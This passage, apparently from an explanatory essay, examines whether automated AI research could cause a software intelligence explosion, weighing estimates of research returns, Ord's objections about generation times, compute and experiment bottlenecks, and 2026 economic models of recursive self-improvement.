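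The estimate of r for linear programming (LP) has a similar problem. It uses the ninefold average speedup that Koch and colleagues measured, while MILP solvers became 50 times faster over about the same period. If the numbers of MILP and LP authors grew at the same rate, simple division would give an r of 2.7 for MILP, compared with 1.5 for LP.

Even the measured rate of progress in vision is very uncertain. The estimated doubling time is nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. Simple division gives an r of 3.3 for a doubling time of 4 months and 0.5 for 25 months. The published interval for r is narrower because it was calculated with the doubling time fixed at nine months.

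Counting authors adds another source of error. In vision, the count includes only papers on both computer vision and deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks. A new subfield starts small and grows quickly, so a narrow count usually makes effort appear to grow faster, which lowers the estimate of r. Counting everyone who works on computer vision would probably give a higher r. Authors also contribute very different amounts of work, and some improvements come from neighbouring fields.

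Simple division overstated r threefold for chess, and it might be as far off for SAT and linear programming, where effort grew even more slowly. The medians in the table correct for this only partly, because a single efficiency figure is weak evidence of how progress responded to effort. The error is probably smaller for vision, because the number of authors doubled about every 13 months.

No single value of r lies in all five intervals. But any value between 1.28 and 2.42 lies in every interval except Stockfish's, and a plausible change to the rating formula raises the Stockfish estimate above 1. r may well differ between domains, since some have much more room for improvement than others, but these estimates can't show that it does. They also can't show that r is above 1 in software generally.

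### Choosing r for AI

Forethought gives most weight to the estimate for computer vision and considers the other four less relevant to advanced AI. The computer vision estimate measures how efficiently image classifiers can be trained, and these are neural networks, like language models. Forethought also mentions a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI suggesting that r is at least as high for language models.

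Stockfish resembles AI research in a different way, because its developers make progress by running huge numbers of experiments. But the estimate for Stockfish measures the returns to more tests, not to more researchers. On fixed hardware, the amount of AI labour could grow much faster than the number of tests it can run.

A more recent analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill covers three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90 percent intervals of 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1. To estimate how fast AI progress could become, they average λ and β across the subfields, which gives 1.40 and 1.01. With those values, each doubling of training efficiency would take 76 percent as long as the last. Training efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months, and progress would become ten times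 faster in about a year and a half.

This forecast depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption, which Ord describes, that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate work and have to coordinate. The next table keeps r at 1.39, as in the forecast, and changes only λ and β. The last row uses Stockfish's λ.

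| λ | β | Each doubling compared with the last | Efficiency gain before progress is ten times faster | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 24% shorter | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 18% shorter | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.39 | 0.28 | 7% shorter | about a billionfold | 4.6 years |

A billionfold gain might well be impossible on fixed hardware, in which case progress would never become ten times faster. An r above 1 therefore isn't enough to predict an explosion on any particular timescale. The pace also depends on whether a vast number of AI researchers could work together productively. Chan and colleagues caution that economists have tested such laws against growth of a few percent a year, and that some research problems have to be solved one after another, however many researchers there are.

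Forethought starts from a faster pace. It estimates that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that full automation could shorten this to a month or two because the AI workforce would be so much larger than the human one. Its examples assume a first doubling of one month and a λ of 1:

- If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. Efficiency still grows about 30-fold in ten months.
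- If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last. After the first month, doublings take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days, and the total time for any number of doublings is less than three months.

For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the best AI systems now improve each year as if their training computation had grown more than 30-fold. That figure includes hardware growth. Even in the case where progress slows down, better software alone would therefore match today's total rate of progress for most of a year.

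### Why the true r could be lower or higher

The historical estimates of r come from years when computing power grew rapidly. Chan and colleagues warn that these estimates may attribute to research effort some gains that were possible only on larger computers. The Transformer is the main example. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 20-fold gain for very small training budgets and a 3,360-fold gain for a typical 2023 budget. Measured in orders of magnitude, the first gain is little more than a third of the second. If r shrank in the same proportion, its central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.4 and 0.7.

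That is an extreme case, because a lab with fixed hardware would still have very large computers, on which existing inventions would keep their value. But new inventions could no longer benefit from growing budgets, so r would probably fall somewhat. Epoch AI acknowledges a related limitation of *GATE* (2025), its model of the economic effects of AI. The model reduces algorithmic progress to a single number, so it can't represent improvements that vary with scale.

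On the other hand, most estimates of r could be too low because they leave out gains from improving a model after its initial training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that these gains are worth a factor of three a year, on top of a factor of three from more efficient initial training. If so, counting both would double the rate of progress, measured in orders of magnitude. It would also double an r calculated by simple division, provided that the same researchers produced both kinds of gain.

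The estimates may also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The derivation depends on running efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers fit on the available chips, but the estimates for AI measure training efficiency. A lab can use more efficient training to build a more capable system instead of running more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable. This assumption could be too pessimistic, because better researchers may matter more than extra ones, or too optimistic, because nobody knows how much more research a system does when trained with twice the effective computation.

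### Ord's objections

The growth law treats progress as continuous, so whenever r is above 1, efficiency becomes infinite on a definite date. In the forecast by Chan and colleagues, this would happen less than two months after progress became ten times faster. Researchers who use such models expect the law to describe part of the path and then fail before efficiency becomes infinite.

Ord argues that the law can fail earlier than they suppose, because AI improves in rounds. A lab has to design, train and start using a better system before that system can help to build the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time.

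Suppose a system's efficiency starts at 1 and, in each three-month round, increases by the square of its value at the start of the round. Efficiency is 2 after three months, then 6, then 42, and 1,806 after a year. It grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite. If it grew continuously by the same rule, it would become infinite at the end of the first three months.

Ord proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years. But if they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, so efficiency stays finite at every date, however much each round adds.

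The forecast by Chan and colleagues would need very short rounds if each doubling required a new system. Its ninth doubling takes about 16 days, but training a leading model can take three months or more. They suggest that labs could keep improving the same model after its initial training, or shorten training with more efficient methods, but they say it is unclear how far this can go. A single round could also bring several doublings. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short, so he expects an explosion to go through phases. Growth would speed up as AI takes over the research and shortens the rounds, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once they can't get any shorter, and then level off.

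Ord also objects to the form of the law. In the standard version, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite in finite time. But if each AI researcher's contribution grows only with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers, growth accelerates without ever becoming infinite. Measurements over a limited range can't distinguish these cases, because the outcome depends on what happens at efficiency levels nobody has reached. Ord would still treat signs of increasing returns as limited evidence for an explosion. He also suggests governments could require leading labs to report their generation times.

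These objections are mainly to infinite growth, and progress could still be dangerously fast without it. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and it never accelerated again, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

### How far an explosion could go

A high r can't last forever, because software can't become infinitely efficient. Ord lists several points where progress might stop, including the best possible neural network and the limits of the available training data. An explosion could end at any of these points, far below the limits of intelligence.

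In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated many possible explosions under different assumptions, including how far software is from its limits. They based that distance partly on interviews about how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, and called the results especially speculative. When readers criticised the range of distances as too narrow, one author agreed that it should be much wider and that dramatic explosions deserved more weight. A wider range could also give more weight to explosions that stop early.

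## How the slowest parts of AI research limit the speedup

A research project combines several jobs, and AI speeds up some far more than others. Estimates of r leave this out, because they treat research effort as one quantity that AI can multiply. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 90 hours of thinking and coding and 10 hours of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding 100 times faster and doesn't change the experiments, the project takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 hours, so it is about 9 times faster. Even if the thinking and coding took no time, the project would still take 10 hours, so it can't become more than 10 times faster.

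This calculation assumes that the project always needs ten hours of experiments. Researchers who can think 100 times as fast might plan more carefully and run fewer of them. The elasticity of substitution (σ) describes how far a fast input can replace a slow one. If thinking becomes 100 times faster relative to experiments, researchers will use 100^σ times as much thinking per experiment. That ratio stays the same if σ is 0 and rises tenfold if σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, the project needs only 1.9 hours of experiments and 1.7 hours of thinking, which would once have taken 171 hours. The total is 3.6 hours, a speedup of 28.

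| σ | Speedup if nine tenths of the work becomes 100 times faster | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 35 | about 370 |
| 1 | 63 | no limit |
| 2 | 90 | no limit |

Economists call two inputs complements if the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. When inputs are complements, the slow one eventually caps the speedup. Tadepalli derives the cap as (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)), where h is the share of the work that stays slow.

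### Code, ideas and judgment

AI research includes having ideas, writing code, running experiments, obtaining data and judging what to try next. Writing code has probably sped up the most. At Anthropic, AI systems' share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. Fifteen of them distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce any number of both. One PhD student pointed out that most research ideas are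 mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas models tend to learn what is typical.

Interviewees named computing power as a possible limit on automated research in 11 interviews and data in five. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. These counts do not reliably reflect opinion across the field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those were recruited through personal contacts and recommendations.

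AI's judgment has improved since those interviews. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic test that compared research decisions by people and by Claude models. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

AI agents do worse when they have to plan a whole series of experiments. *MLS-Bench* (2026) asked five agents to improve the training of language models. Normally, each agent could make three full-size test runs. In a second version, agents could use the computation for two of those runs on as many experiments as they liked, of any size. This freedom generally led to worse results. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget.

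METR (2026) measures the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement. Agents outperform people only on smaller budgets. One test used NanoGPT, a program that trains a small language model and that volunteers compete to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues report that human work on it costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup. The agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. The agent's curve comes from a single run, so the exact budget is unreliable. But the pattern suggests that agents quickly use up the easy ideas and that people still find more of the difficult ones.

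### Computation for experiments

Even excellent ideas need testing, which takes computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024, and the final training of its models only 10 percent. AI systems that do research run on the same chips as the experiments, so if the hardware is fixed, each additional system leaves less computation for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

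Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for researchers and computation from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If a company can easily replace people with computation, it should respond by buying much more computation per employee. The results depend on what one assumes the companies were buying:

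- If total computation is what matters, σ is about 2.6, so computation and researchers are substitutes.
- If the number of experiments near the size of the leading models is what matters, σ is about −0.1. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the inputs are strong complements.

The estimates differ because the leading models grew so quickly. Each operation became cheaper, but the cost of an experiment on a model of leading size rose faster than wages. Over the same period, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computation. If computation is measured in operations, they seem to have bought more because the price fell, but if it is measured in experiments, they seem to have spent more because they needed the experiments despite the rising price.

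Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, they also assumed that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training. You's estimate for the same company and year implies a ratio about nine times as high, though the two may define research differently. A constant ratio also keeps the number of leading-size experiments fixed, which Whitfill and Wu warn could make their second estimate badly wrong. Their first estimate falls to 1.5 if they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.9 if they calculate computing prices differently. The drop to 0.9 crosses the line from substitutes to complements, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar.

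The value of σ changes the condition for accelerating progress on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, the gain from extra AI labour is scaled down by labour's share of research spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that share at about a third. Doubling the AI workforce would then raise research effort by only 26 percent, and the paper's estimates of r would fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. If σ is below 1, extra AI labour eventually adds almost nothing. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

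A cap can still be very high. One version of the formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* has a σ of about 0.83, which would cap software progress at about 30 times today's pace, even with unlimited, superhumanly intelligent AI labour. At that pace, a decade of progress would take four months.

### How much computation past inventions needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 inventions used to train two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computation used for the experiments in the papers that introduced them. About half needed no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. About half would also have been possible on hardware no more powerful than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine needed almost no computation, because they carried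 out the same mathematics more efficiently and could be checked without training a model.

The Transformer needed about 4 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/300 of the typical training budget that Gundlach and colleagues assume for 2023, so the largest scale-dependent improvement in language models came from fairly small experiments. But those experiments couldn't show how large the Transformer's advantage would become, and Barnett's figures leave out later tests at larger scales. They also leave out failed experiments, which may have used far more computation than the successful ones.

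The computation used to develop inventions has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If that growth reflects a real need, an invention three years from now will take about 16 times as much computation as one today, and a lab with fixed hardware could develop far fewer of them. But researchers tend to use the computers they have, so the growth may overstate what they need. Barnett expects they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner if computation were scarce.

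Earlier interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* help explain why the evidence is so mixed. Small experiments tend to be limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code, which AI can reduce a lot. But some algorithms work only at large scales, so small experiments would miss them.

Ho and Whitfill called for experiments, arguing that better statistics on existing data would not settle the matter. They suggested giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets, testing how well results from small training runs carry over to large ones, and measuring how much progress comes from better data. Patel and Han have since measured the contribution of data at small scale. But in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, still listed a trial with random amounts of labour and computation among the evidence they wanted.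 Such a trial would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI agents. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computation, or both.

### Whether better software stretches the hardware

More efficient software might remove the bottleneck by itself. Forethought points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Because both inputs double together, how well one can replace the other no longer matters, and the outcome depends on r again.

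Whitfill and Wu respond that the lab will also use the better software to train a more capable leading model on the same chips. Experiments near the size of that model take as large a share of the lab's computation as before, so the lab can't run more of them.

The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can find the next improvement by experimenting on models much smaller than the best ones. If a result at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the result at full size, a lab can run a thousand experiments with the computation needed for one full-size experiment. Whitfill and Wu assume that this ratio is fixed. Chan and colleagues think that more research could plausibly improve such predictions. If so, AI systems could ease the shortage of computation by learning to predict full-size results better.

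Scale-dependent improvements create a different problem for a loop on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = T × (the smaller of A and T)

T is training computation and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T stays at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 increases capability from 100 to 10,000. If AI researchers then raise A to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 because the lab doesn't have enough computation to benefit from the better algorithms.

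The real limit may be much less strict. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they expected larger computers to arrive. A lab with fixed hardware would have good reason to look for improvements that work at its own scale, as university groups already do to some extent. We can't tell from past progress how well that search would work, because the leading labs have never had to rely on it.

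### Economic models from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI research is to an acceleration that could sustain itself without more people or hardware. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and ask how much one extra point must raise research productivity:

1. They assume that the return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
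2. When training computation grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, the index rises by about 6.5 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation.
3. For progress to accelerate, each point must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.
4. Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the effect of AI on productivity was unclear and perhaps zero. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point.

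By this calculation, the loop is not yet strong enough for acceleration. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from people judging their own productivity, but the gain per point also seems to be rising. The threshold is uncertain too. If the return to research were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate, the threshold would be only 8 percent, and acceleration would seem to have begun already, based on the same data.

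Their model also allows for growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. Suppose training has two necessary stages and AI can improve only one. That stage soon takes almost no computation, but the total can't fall below what the other stage needs, just as the experiments limited the speedup in the 100-hour project. A spurt can also end because a component reaches its own limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed on that chip.

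Tadepalli asks whether AI can take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough to keep raising the cap on the speedup. In the model, each doubling of AI's time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. If the slow tenth in the 100-hour example with a σ of 0 were human work instead of experiments, the cap would rise from 10 to 25 after one doubling and to 62 after another.

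An explosion in this model requires the returns to research to stay above 1 for both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations, which suggests that the number of AI researchers the chips can run is a tighter limit than the range of tasks those researchers can do.

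Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computation needed for experiments, which could add another condition for an explosion. It also assumes that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length, which was not true of GPT-5 in METR's tests. If judgment is hard for reasons other than task length, a longer time horizon might barely change that part of research.

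According to Tadepalli, the model works in almost the same way as earlier models of AI and economic growth, including one by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026). These models apply the same reasoning to the whole economy, where economists call the slow parts weak links. Making computer chips, for example, takes design, materials, factories and electricity. If AI makes chip design almost free, output still depends on the other three. The argument is strongest when production needs a fixed amount of each input, and weaker when people can replace a slow input or AI can eventually speed it up.

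Full automation might not remove every weak link. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only so many researchers can usefully work at once. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million AI researchers would need ways to divide the work without repeating it. AI systems can share code and results much more easily than people can, which might allow a large one-time jump. After that, progress could accelerate at full speed only if coordination methods improved as fast as the AI workforce grew. Nobody has measured whether they would. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem and a fixed amount of time to see when extra agents stop helping.

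### No lasting acceleration

The best argument for this outcome is that AI research needs large experiments, and better software can't replace them. AI might still speed up research considerably at first, as in the 100-hour project, but the pace would then settle at a level that depends on hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes this view. It assumes that algorithmic progress depends on the supply of computing power, not researchers, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. It defends the assumption as plausible and convenient but doesn't test it.

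AI would still improve in this case, because companies would keep buying chips, but the pace would depend largely on investment, factories and electricity. If growth in computing power slowed, AI progress would slow too. Physical experiments could benefit from better planning and analysis, but the demands on the people running them would change gradually, and governments would have more warning.

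### Acceleration in AI research and similar fields

AI research may be able to accelerate without advances in slower fields. Its feedback loop needs only the abilities that improve AI software, and many of these involve tasks with quick, clear tests. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in such narrow abilities than broadly. They expect the gains to be concentrated in software, mathematics, games and related areas, perhaps including computational chemistry.

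Physical experiments would then become the slow part of many projects. Suppose a new drug takes one year of computer work and nine years of laboratory work and clinical trials. If AI makes only the computer work instantaneous, the drug takes nine years instead of ten. Scientists might have far more promising molecules than they could test.

The wider economy could also change much more slowly than AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. They may be bad at forecasting a sudden acceleration, but their answers about the past three years show that very capable AI can exist for some time before most firms notice much effect.

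Slow physical work could also make some risks worse. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But people still have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine, while a virus spreads by itself.

### Acceleration that spreads

The best argument for a broad acceleration is that the slow parts could speed up too, because a fast loop in AI research would produce systems that could work on the bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that even a narrow system that searches only for better benchmark scores might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples or to keep learning while in use. Either would help greatly in fields where data are scarce and experiments are expensive.

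Hardware could also be part of the feedback loop. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, and AI could improve chip design. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can trigger an explosion even though some tasks are hard to automate. The model shows that bottlenecks don't rule out a broad acceleration, but nobody knows which tasks would be hard to automate or for how long.

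In this scenario, physical experiments would speed up partly because AI could choose them better and combine their results. Robots could also run many more of them at once. Some waiting would remain, because cells need time to grow and more robots can't make a five-year trial finish in one year. Researchers would need reliable simulations or other early signs of the result to avoid that wait. In the drug example, cutting the nine years of physical work to three would make the whole project about three times as fast, a much larger gain than eliminating the computer work.

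The effects on the economy would eventually be much larger than in a narrow acceleration, but they would depend on construction, manufacturing and public consent. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose productivity no number of today's engineers could double within ten minutes, although better robots might later rebuild it much faster. Political resistance may be harder to overcome through engineering. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026.
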